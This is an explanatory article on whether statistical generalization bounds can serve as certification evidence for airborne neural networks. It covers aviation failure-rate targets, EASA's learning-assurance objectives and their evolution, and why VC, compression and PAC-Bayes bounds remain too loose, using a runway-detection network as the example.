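# Statistical generalization bounds as certification evidence for airborne neural networks

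## What aircraft certification requires and what a generalization bound says

A generalization bound limits, with a stated confidence, how far a trained model's error on new data can exceed the error its developers measured. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which studies when a model fitted to some examples will also work on others. Regulators and manufacturers have proposed them as evidence for certification, the process by which an aviation authority accepts that an aircraft and its equipment are safe enough to fly. The proposals concern neural networks that developers train on the ground and then freeze, so they don't change in flight.

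Much of the early work came from two joint projects of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports that this project examined how neural networks generalize and how a safety assessment could account for them, using a camera-based landing guidance system as its worked example.

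A network of that kind will serve as the running example. During an approach, a camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the view ahead several times a second. For each image, the network outputs whether a runway is visible and, if so, where its four corners are in the image. Conventional software combines the corners with the runway's known dimensions to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point, smooths successive estimates, and sends the result to the pilot's display or the autopilot. The network makes an error on an image if it misses a runway, detects one that is not there, or places a corner more than a set number of pixels from its true position. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), mistakes at this stage carry through to later calculations and could compromise the whole guidance system.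 Daedalean has flight-tested a landing system of this type in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which published a report on it in 2022.

### Failure conditions and their permitted rates

Certification of a large aeroplane starts from the failure conditions that could occur. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard that one or more failures or errors contribute to, considering the phase of flight and conditions such as weather. In its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and allows each class to occur at a different frequency.

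| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
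| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The computer scientist John Rushby notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that the European figures for the three most severe classes are the same, and he gives a derivation of the smallest one. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a fleet total of about 10⁷ hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, or 100 conditions in all. If no catastrophe is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each condition may occur about once in 10⁷ × 100 hours, which is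 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same figure can be derived from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of those due to systems. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together, or 10⁻⁹ for each of 100 conditions. Modern fleets are larger and fly more than this arithmetic assumes, but the figure has not changed. It limits the average rate of a single failure condition over all the hours that the type flies.

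In addition to setting a numerical probability requirement, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions. It treats a calculated probability as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The numerical requirements were introduced in the 1980s to supplement engineering judgment.

The runway network has no class of its own, because classes are assigned to the effects of failures. If the network only draws an outline on a display while the pilot looks at the runway in clear weather, a wrong outline may have only a minor effect. If it steers an automatic landing in cloud and nothing else on board checks the position, the same wrong corners could destroy the aircraft. Rushby notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. For example, the crew has a reason to go around if the network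 stops reporting a runway, but not if it confidently reports one 50 metres to the left of the real runway.

### Why ordinary software has no failure probability

For hardware, engineers can estimate failure rates from the service records of similar parts. Software does not wear out. It fails when the aircraft meets a situation that the developers handled wrongly, and it will fail again whenever that situation recurs. The FAA accordingly separates a failure, in which a component no longer functions as intended, from an error, which includes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. (In machine learning, "error" means a wrong output, and the word has that sense in every bound below.)

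Developers of simple systems can look for such mistakes by testing exhaustively. For complex systems, the FAA considers exhaustive testing impossible or impractical and accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their mistakes. Under ARP4754A, the industry's recommended practice for developing aircraft and systems, engineers determine how much work is needed by assigning each function a development assurance level from A to E, according to the worst failure condition it could cause. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that protection elsewhere in the design can also affect the level. For example, an independent monitor that catches bad runway positions might lower the level of the network it checks. The software then inherits a level, and DO-178C, the standard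 for airborne software, lists the objectives for that level.

In the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 of these objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. They cover things such as reviews, records and traceability from each requirement to the code and tests. Engineers write test cases with known correct results for each requirement, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing requirement, a missing test or a function that nobody asked for. At Level A, the measure is strict enough that the requirements need almost as many branches as the code.

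None of this yields a failure rate. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of an industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, states that safety assessments treat software's contribution "on a purely qualitative basis". The working assumption is that the right level of assurance keeps design mistakes from contributing to the hazard at all. The reason, according to the older edition of the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), is that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after development and testing.

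Analysts calculate the hardware's share of the 10⁻⁹ target for flight control, but nobody measures whether Level A software meets it. Writers outside the field often miss this. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites the target, together with DO-178, as proof that verifiable quantitative thresholds are possible for highly complex systems.

The method's reputation is open to question. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, but he also credited the industry's conservatism and its habit of learning from accidents. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have since complicated that record, because flight control software acted on data from a faulty sensor, much as its requirements specified. Rushby also points out that the scheme assigns rates to failure conditions while its objectives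 all concern correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

### Where a trained network departs from this

The software argument depends on written requirements and readable code, and the runway network has neither in the usual sense. Its developers can write "detect the runway at up to three nautical miles", but they cannot write down what makes a patch of pixels a runway, so they supply thousands of labelled examples. The code that runs in the aircraft is a repetitive sequence of multiplications and additions. A single test image will exercise nearly all of it, so full coverage proves very little. A good network differs from a useless one in the values of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer can trace one weight to one requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning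 Systems* (2023) identifies this missing link between lines of code and requirements as a gap in the current process.

Redman and colleagues think that training data cannot stand in for the requirements, at least with the practice of 2020. A dataset may leave out situations that matter, and nothing guarantees that it resembles what the aircraft will meet. Imperceptible changes to an image can also alter the output, which undermines human review. They conclude that the existing standards remain necessary but are insufficient. The difficulty grows with the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can satisfy the relatively few Level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and conventional software development.

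Statistics offers a different kind of support. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose computing a generalization bound for the learned component and using it in the hazard analysis, much as engineers use a hardware part's failure rate. They acknowledge that this is more ambitious than the treatment of conventional software. Ordinary flight software has never been required to have such a number.

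### Datasets and the two errors

The runway network learns by supervised learning. Developers collect pairs of an input and its correct answer, here an image and the true corner positions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its answers come close to the correct ones. Developers divide the pairs into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to compare candidate networks and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until they have a single finished network to assess. Cima and colleagues allow developers to test several models on it, but only under careful control, since otherwise the guarantees may not hold. For example, if a team tests twenty networks and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

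The names of the data sets can mislead, because in aviation "validation" normally means checking that the requirements are complete and correct. Redman and colleagues call their third set "verification" data and run it through the executable code on the target hardware.

Every dataset also needs a boundary, set by the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of conditions in which the developers specify that the network works. For the runway network, the ODD might include daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways, and approach angles between 2.5 and 4 degrees. It may include both a clear noon and a low winter sun, but it does not specify the operating distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in service. EASA's concept paper on machine learning therefore treats both the completeness and the representativeness of datasets as challenges for applicants.

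The in-sample error, E_in, is the fraction of training images on which the network errs. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the probability that it errs on a new image from the same source. Developers can calculate E_in, but they cannot directly observe E_out, which is the error that matters to passengers. The difference, E_out − E_in, is the generalization gap. It is usually positive because training fits the network to quirks of the training images as well as to features that runways share.

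### The form of every bound

A generalization bound limits that gap. In words: with probability at least 1 minus delta over the draw of the data, the gap is at most epsilon. In symbols:

Pr( E_out − E_in ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the datasets that could have been collected. If a great many teams each gathered their own images from the same source and trained a network by the same method, at most a fraction δ of them would draw a sample that left their network's gap larger than ε. The team that built the actual network cannot know whether its own sample is one of these.

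In the typical form that Kaindl and Kramer give, E_out is at most E_in plus ε, which developers cannot choose freely because it depends on the data, on δ and on the family of models from which training selects. The inequality must hold for every model in the family at once, because nobody knows in advance which one training will select, and a richer family generally means a larger ε. A test set avoids this increase because the team finishes the network before using the test images. The bound then has to cover only that network, and the measured test error replaces E_in.

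The bound assumes that the examples and the new data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution. Consecutive frames from one landing approach are not independent because they are nearly identical, and a change of season may change the distribution.

Suppose, for illustration, that the runway network errs on 1% of its training images and that a bound gives ε = 0.5% at δ = 0.001. Three numbers are now in play:

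- The error rate is how often the network is wrong. The team measured 1%, and the bound puts the out-of-sample rate at no more than 1.5%.
- The tolerance, ε, is the allowance of half a percentage point between those two figures.
- The confidence is 1 − δ, or 99.9%. It describes how far to trust the 1.5% limit, given that the sample might have been unlucky.

The most serious mistake is to confuse δ with the failure rate. A team that sets δ to 10⁻⁹ has shown with near certainty that the error rate is below some limit, but that limit may still be 2%. A very small δ is easy to obtain because shrinking δ usually takes little extra data, while shrinking ε takes a great deal.

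E_out is also an average over the whole source of images. If one runway with odd markings supplies a thousandth of the images and the network fails on all of them, that runway adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. The bound can therefore hold even if the network fails on every approach to that runway.

### Vacuous bounds

In the textbook sense, a bound is vacuous if it excludes nothing. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a theorem that limits the runway network's error to 100%, or to 340%, is true but useless. Such bounds occur in practice. Kaindl and Kramer report that traditional bounds do not work for deep networks because these networks have such a large capacity to fit data, even though they often perform very well on new data.

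Aviation needs a second, stricter sense, in which a bound is vacuous relative to a target if it is too loose to show that the network meets that target. The 1.5% limit above is informative by academic standards, but if the safety assessment allows only one error in a million images, the limit is 15,000 times too high. It cannot distinguish a network that meets the requirement from one that misses it by a factor of a thousand. A better network would not solve the problem by itself, because the bound adds ε to the measured error. With ε at 0.5%, even if the network made no errors in development, the bound would show only that its error rate is at most one in 200 images.

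## What EASA and industry documents ask applicants to show

EASA first addressed generalization bounds in a 2020 research report and has since included them in its guidance. The guidance is not binding law, but applicants with neural networks have little else to work from, and EASA can make guidance a condition of approval for an individual project.

### The 2020 report

EASA and Daedalean released *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) in March 2020. The published version was an extract of the full report, according to Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). The project behind the report worked out a development process for learning assurance. This is EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, as development assurance does for ordinary software.

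Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from system requirements to design and code, then back up through tests of each part to tests of the whole. The CoDANN project added a second V in the middle to make a W. In the version reprinted in EASA and Daedalean's second report, developers write requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, plan the learning process, train the model and verify the result. They then convert the model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, verify it again, check the data and the learning independently, and return to the usual system tests.

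The middle of the W-shaped development process has to make up for requirements that nobody can write. The runway network's developers work from labelled images instead, and they need a reason to believe that good performance on those images will carry over to others. Section 5.3.3 of the CoDANN report turns to statistical learning theory for this, since guaranteeing performance on unseen data is one of the field's main goals.

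A generalization bound limits how often a network errs overall. It can't directly replace a requirement, because it doesn't show that the network behaves correctly in each situation the requirements describe. For example, if the requirement is to detect every paved runway in the ODD, a network that misses one snow-covered runway violates it, but the same network can still meet the bound if its misses are rare enough in total.

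The report also identified the main obstacle, which is that the theoretical limits for large models such as neural networks are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. When EASA announced the report, it called the work "a first major step" towards defining learning assurance and noted that the project had relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case. EASA's next task was to generalize the results into guidance that others could apply.

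### The concept papers

EASA published that guidance as concept papers. It circulated a draft in spring 2021, which Aviation Today (2021) described as a baseline of development requirements for AI that helps people make decisions. The finished version, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, followed in December 2021. In March 2024, EASA replaced it with Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which expanded the pages on learning assurance from about 20 to nearly 40.

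The levels in these titles describe how people and the AI system divide the work. A Level 1 system assists a person, while a Level 2 system works with a person and may decide or act under that person's oversight. The runway network would probably be Level 1 if it drew an outline on the pilot's display, and Level 2 if it guided an autopilot that the pilot supervised. The level doesn't depend on how severe the failure conditions are, so a Level 1 system can still be safety-critical.

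Each issue pairs objectives, which state what the applicant should achieve, with anticipated means of compliance, which provisionally describe how to achieve it. The guidance covers only models that stay fixed in service. EASA asks applicants to confirm that their system cannot learn online, and for now it will not accept systems that learn online.

### What Issue 02 asks for

Objective LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." It belongs to the planning stage, before the team trains the network. In the anticipated means of compliance, EASA refers applicants to statistical learning theory and gives the form of bound set out earlier. It adds that more data generally tightens the bound.

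EASA describes the out-of-sample error as the "expected operational error", which is accurate only if the data represent real operations. EASA recognizes this condition in data objective DM-07, where it calls assessing the data's completeness and representativeness a prerequisite for deriving bounds.

LM-04 sets no value for ε or δ, so a literal reading would allow an applicant to report a vacuous bound. Under another objective, LM-02, applicants state the performance they expect on each dataset and acceptable levels for measures such as robustness. EASA accepts that these levels depend on the use case.

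EASA also repeats the CoDANN report's conclusion that bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It hopes that sharper bounds will appear "in a foreseeable future". Until then, applicants can obtain a bound in the testing phase, but they need a large test set in addition to the training set. EASA kept the objective while acknowledging that the theory it cites first usually gives bounds that are too large to be useful for the networks applicants most want to use.

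The fallback also delays the evidence. In principle, a team could use a bound computed from the model and its training data to learn early that it has too few images. It can compute a bound from the test set only after training, when correcting a shortfall is expensive. EASA warns that if the team changes its data or training because of disappointing test results, the test set may no longer be valid, and the team may need a new, independent one.

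Under Objective LM-09, the applicant evaluates the trained model on the test set, documents the result and reports the measured performance back to the engineers who assess failure conditions. EASA also asks applicants to explain any difference between the measures used here and those used for LM-04. Such differences are likely. For example, the runway team might have a bound on how often a corner is more than five pixels from its true position, but this does not directly limit how often the calculated position is more than ten metres off, which is what the safety engineers need to know.

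LM-09 concerns measured performance and includes no instruction to add the bound's allowance for an unlucky sample. Suppose the network errs on 30 of 10,000 test images. The measured rate is 0.3%, but the out-of-sample rate could be somewhat higher. A cautious safety assessment would use the upper limit, which applicants have to connect to the measured rate themselves.

Under objective LM-14, EASA asks applicants to check their generalization bounds against the test set and record evidence that the bounds hold. In the earlier example, the upper bound on the error rate for new images was 1.5%. If the network is wrong on 120 of 10,000 test images, or 1.2%, the result is consistent with the bound. An error rate of 4% would contradict it. A rate of 1.55% would be inconclusive, because chance alone could explain an excess that small.

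This check is most useful when the bound is tight enough for test results to contradict it. A vacuous bound always passes, since no test can find an error rate above 100%. LM-04 and LM-14 together can therefore reveal an overly optimistic bound, but a bound too loose to be informative has to be identified in the safety assessment, by comparing it with the failure rate that the aircraft can tolerate.

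LM-14 also fits poorly with the fallback, because a team that derives its bound from the test set cannot independently verify that bound on the same images. The team could split the test images into two groups, using one to calculate the bound and the other to check it, but each group would be smaller and the bound looser. It could also treat the calculation as meeting both objectives, but then LM-14 would add nothing.

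Evidence about a trained network also doesn't automatically apply to the version installed on the aircraft. Engineers often convert the network before installing it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and the converted network may give different answers on some images. A bound for the original network doesn't cover these differences. EASA asks applicants to verify under objective IMP-06 that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties, and to evaluate the converted model on the test set.

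The difficulty of providing bounds limits where applicants can use unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in data without correct answers attached. Without those answers, the team has no ordinary training error to start from. EASA expects LM-04 and LM-14 to be harder to satisfy in this case, and gives that as one reason for restricting its guidance on unsupervised learning to components at development assurance level D, or similarly low levels on the scales for air traffic systems. The restriction does not apply to the runway network, because its training images are labeled. EASA did not extend the Level D limit to supervised networks, even though it considers the bounds for large ones too loose.

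### How Proposed Issue 03 divides the objective

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It adds techniques including reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). It also extends the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) allowed comments until 12 August and described the document as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

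*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) traces the objectives from one issue to the next and reports that EASA has split LM-04 in two. The a priori part, S-LM-06, concerns what a team can establish in advance from the model and the training data, while the a posteriori part, SU-LM-14, concerns what it can establish by examining the finished model.

| Issue 02 | What the applicant should do | Proposed Issue 03 |
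|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalization bounds | S-LM-06 (a priori) and SU-LM-14 (a posteriori) |
| LM-09 | Evaluate the trained model on the test set | SU-LM-10 |
| LM-14 | Verify the bounds on the test set | SU-LM-14 |

LM-14 and the second half of LM-04 thus fall under the same objective, which would remove the awkward step of verifying a test-set bound on the same images used to compute it. Issue 02 marks objectives for supervised and unsupervised learning with "SL" and "UL", so the prefix "S" probably means supervised learning only and "SU" both kinds. If so, EASA would no longer expect an a priori bound for unsupervised learning, where it had foreseen the most trouble.

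Supervised networks would still face the a priori objective, and Christensen and colleagues consider statistical bounds too loose to satisfy it for large networks. An a priori calculation could still help with planning, because the team would have to state the size of its model family and the amount of data before training. It is unclear whether EASA would accept a loose bound for that purpose.

Christensen and colleagues propose avoiding statistics altogether for functions whose correct outputs are already in a table. Their example is collision avoidance, where the table gives the correct advice for each combination of positions and movements. At 4 GiB or more, the table is too big for current aircraft computers, so they train small networks to reproduce it and check them on every entry. Wherever a network gives the wrong advice, they store the correct entry in a second, much smaller table,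 which the system consults first. In a simplified system for horizontal manoeuvres, the networks reproduced 99.65% of entries on average, and the networks and correction table together took up 4.76 MiB.

Since the check covers every entry, the combined system makes no errors on the table and has no generalization gap there. Christensen and colleagues argue that this is stronger than the statistical bound in LM-04 and that it satisfies SU-LM-14 by construction. They don't make the same claim for S-LM-06. The guarantee applies only to the points listed in the table, and in flight the system rounds each real situation to the nearest listed point. The method can't be used for the runway network, because nobody can list every possible image of a runway with its correct corners.

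### Legal weight and the route to binding rules

In European aviation law, the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the rules that the European Commission adopts under it are binding. Below them, EASA issues certification specifications, other detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance. Applicants can expect EASA to accept that they have met a rule if they follow the corresponding acceptable means of compliance, but they may propose another method.

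The concept papers have less weight than any of these. EASA says that neither Issue 01 nor Issue 02 is definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that the information in them is no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". It uses "should" in the objectives. The CoDANN reports have even less weight, and the second states that it is for information purposes only.

A concept paper can nevertheless affect a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA records how an applicant will resolve a new or disputed point. In Issue 02, EASA says it may refer to the paper's guidance in these items. If EASA cited LM-04 in the review item for a runway network, the applicant would have to provide a bound or persuade EASA to accept other evidence, though another applicant might face different terms.

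EASA began to turn the guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The Act affects aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. Those requirements include suitable accuracy and robustness, and sufficiently representative data, but not generalization bounds. The Act therefore gives EASA a reason to regulate performance and data but does not oblige it to keep LM-04.

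The notice is a generic proposal with no legal force. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to add the framework to the regulations for individual fields, such as aircraft design. Most of the effect on aircraft manufacturers would come from that second notice.

This work was still under way in early September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed Issue 03 as a proposal and mentioned only the first notice. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements. EASA's conference paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they have verified that the model meets its "generalisation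 and robustness properties". None of the questions is about bounds, which suggests that EASA cares more about whether applicants show generalization than whether they use bounds to do so.

The practical detail may come from an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, which a joint working group of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been writing under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA described the group's work as unfinished in 2021 and 2024, and Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in 2026, using the designation AS6983. They also describe an earlier certification argument for a collision avoidance network that matched evidence on generalization and performance to the draft standard's learning assurance objectives.

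Publication alone would not make the standard a legal requirement. DO-178C also began as an industry document, and it has its present role in Europe because EASA recognizes it in AMC 20-115D, an acceptable means of compliance. If EASA recognized the new standard in the same way, the standard's treatment of generalization would probably matter more to applicants than the wording of LM-04, because they could follow an accepted method instead of negotiating their own.

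EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it expected to refine the means of compliance for both LM-04 and LM-14 with results from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), an EU-funded research project. When MLEAP ended, EASA reported that generalization guarantees had been one of the project's three main subjects and that the researchers had proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process. Christensen and colleagues' account suggests that loose bounds for large networks remained a problem after this work.

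### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts from the applications that companies bring to it and expects broader standards to follow, whereas EASA began with general objectives and is working towards individual applications. The FAA began formal work on the subject in about 2022, later than EASA, and set out its plans in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. For each project, it uses issue papers to identify the evidence it needs.

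The FAA has nevertheless examined the European method. Its project with Daedalean used the company's landing guidance system to test whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's own certification and development assurance processes. According to Future Transport News, the results were meant to inform future policy and standards, including those for "non-required safety enhancing equipment". An aircraft can be certified without such equipment, so the FAA can use it to gain experience with neural networks before an aircraft depends on one. The report did not commit the FAA to adopting the process or the bounds within it.

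In practice, the two authorities are closer than their strategies suggest. An FAA issue paper serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item, and until general rules exist, both authorities decide what evidence a neural network needs one project at a time. With EASA, however, the runway team would start from a published objective to provide a bound and would have to explain any departure from it. With the FAA, the team would propose its own evidence and would need a bound only if the FAA asked for one or the team chose to rely on it.

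## Bounds computed from the model and its training data

For objective LM-04, EASA points applicants first to a kind of bound that needs no test set. A team calculates it from its training images and the family of networks that training could have produced. The theory is easiest to follow starting with a family that contains only one network.

### From one network to a finite set

Suppose the team fixes a single runway network before it collects any data, and then runs it on N independent images. E_in will usually be close to E_out, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses is usually close to a half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the sample will mislead the team:

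Pr( E_out − E_in > ε ) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

With 10,000 images, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than two percentage points is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

Training undermines this argument, because it favours candidates that happened to do well on the same images by luck. The usual remedy is a union bound: the chance that at least one of M networks has a misleading sample is no more than the sum of the M separate chances, or M × e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for the tolerance gives

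ε = √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.001, the tolerance is 1.9 percentage points for one network and 2.6 for a thousand. The tolerance grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so ln M is about 22 million. A million training images then give a tolerance of 3.3, or 330%, which makes the bound vacuous. The team would need about 110 billion images to bring the tolerance down to 0.01.

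### VC dimension and the formula EASA prints

Counting every setting of the weights makes M larger than necessary, since many settings give identical answers on every image. It also fails for weights that can take any real value, because M is then infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved both problems in 1971 by comparing the network's errors on the training set with its errors on an imaginary second set of the same size. If E_out were much higher than E_in, the network would probably make more errors on the second set. The argument then involves only 2N images, and two networks that err on the same ones count as one.

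The number of remaining distinct error patterns depends on the VC dimension, d_vc, which is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Straight lines in a plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three points in every possible way if the points form a triangle, but cannot do this for any four points. Once 2N exceeds d_vc, the number of patterns is at most (2eN/d_vc)^d_vc, which grows far more slowly than if it doubled with each image. The logarithm of this bound replaces ln M.

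EASA prints one version of the result in its guidance on LM-04:

E_out − E_in < √( (d_vc × ln(2N/d_vc) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

For an illustrative VC dimension of one million, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Limit on the generalization gap |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.83 |
| 100 million | 0.23 |
| 120 billion | 0.01 |

At δ = 0.001, the last term adds only 6.9 to a sum that is already in the hundreds of thousands or more.

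Even these figures are favourable. The version in Vapnik's textbooks adds 1 to the first logarithm, which raises the value for a million examples from 0.83 to 1.30. A dimension of one million is also small for a network that processes images. According to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, the VC dimension of an ordinary network grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers. A dimension of one million therefore corresponds to a ten-layer network with roughly 100,000 weights, while networks that detect objects in images commonly have millions of weights.

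The square root makes precision expensive, because halving the gap takes about four times as much data. A network that makes no errors in training escapes this. If its true error rate were above ε, it would get N independent images right with a probability below e^(−εN). Adding up over M networks gives

ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / N

so halving ε takes only about twice the data. For infinite families, the VC term again replaces ln M.

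The permitted rates for minor and major failure conditions, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, can serve as rough reference points, although the bounds here apply to errors per image. With a VC dimension of one million and no training errors, a bound of 10⁻³ requires about 10 billion training images and a bound of 10⁻⁵ about 1.5 trillion. A camera taking ten pictures a second would need more than 4,700 years to collect 1.5 trillion images, even if successive frames were independent.

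The VC bound must hold for the worst possible source of data, and real networks often do better. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* describes early experiments on networks that learned simple functions. In some cases, the average error fell exponentially with the number of examples, much faster than the bound suggests. In others, it fell in proportion to one over the number of examples, the same rate as the bound. These averages are encouraging, but an applicant needs a limit for one particular network, and the experiments don't show which pattern the runway team's task will follow.

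### Margins, norms and compression

The VC bound is the same for every network in the family, whatever its weights. Later bounds use properties of the trained network.

One such property is the margin. A classifier usually produces a score for each possible answer, and the margin on an image is the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest. If margins are wide, small changes to the weights don't change any answers, so the bound need not distinguish between neighbouring networks. Margins need a common scale, however, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without improving the network. Theorists therefore compare margins with norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. A typical bound has the form

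E_out ≤ (share of training images with margin below γ) + C × R / (γ√N) + a small term for δ

where γ is a margin that the team chooses, R grows with the product of the layers' norms, and C collects constants and logarithms.

These bounds can be loose because the product can far exceed the amount by which the network stretches any real image. If each of ten layers can triple the length of its input, for example, the product is about 59,000. The MLEAP researchers applied a norm bound to a network with 22 million weights. The bound was 62,218 before training, when they had to assume limits on the norms, and 147 after training, when they could measure them. Both values limit the gap in average loss (a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability), on a task where a network that gave all answers the same probability would have a loss of 2.3.

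In *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues observed that when they disturbed the values at one layer of a trained network, the disturbance faded on its way to the output. This allowed them to compress the network, describing each layer with far fewer numbers while keeping the outputs on the training data almost the same. Their bound uses this smaller count. EASA mentions the method as a way to obtain stronger bounds. However, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, so the runway team would have to install that version or find another way to limit how often the two versions disagree.

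The finite-set formula shows how much compression aviation would need. If a network can be described in b bits, using a code that the team fixed in advance, ln M is about 0.69 × b. Suppose the team has a million independent images, no training errors and δ = 0.001. To show an error rate of at most 10⁻³, it would have to describe the network in at most about 1,400 bits. For 10⁻⁵, the limit would be four bits, which can distinguish only 16 networks.

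### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", has given the best values for large networks. Rather than counting networks, the team assigns a probability distribution, called the prior, P, over all possible settings of the weights before looking at the training data. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, concentrated on settings that work well. To process an image, the system draws a set of weights at random from Q.

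The cost of learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved away from P. The MLEAP researchers used this version, due to David McAllester:

E_out(Q) ≤ E_in(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) )

Here E_in(Q) and E_out(Q) are averages over the random draws. If P gives equal weight to M networks and Q selects one of them, the divergence is ln M and the bound is close to the finite-set bound. PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound when many neighbouring settings work about equally well, because Q can then stay broad and closer to P. With 60,000 images and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.20 for a divergence of 5,000 and 0.018 for a divergence of zero. A version by Matthias Seeger is tighter when the training error is close to zero, for much the same reason as in the finite case.

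The guarantee applies to a system that draws new weights for each image, but flight software should behave repeatably. The team could instead take a majority vote over many draws. The vote's error rate is at most twice the average for a single draw, but the aircraft's computer would have to run the network many times for each image.

### The best values for real networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. The networks classified handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9 and were trained on 55,000 images from the standard MNIST dataset. Dziugaite and Roy trained each network in the ordinary way and then adjusted Q to make the bound as small as possible, mainly by finding how much random variation each weight could tolerate. For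 a network with about 472,000 weights, the upper bound on the error rate was 16.1%, and the error rate on test images was 3.4%.

Two years later, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes with compression in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, using a prior that favoured networks with short descriptions. For ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, their upper bound on the error rate was 96.5%, only 3.4 percentage points below the 99.9% expected from random guessing.

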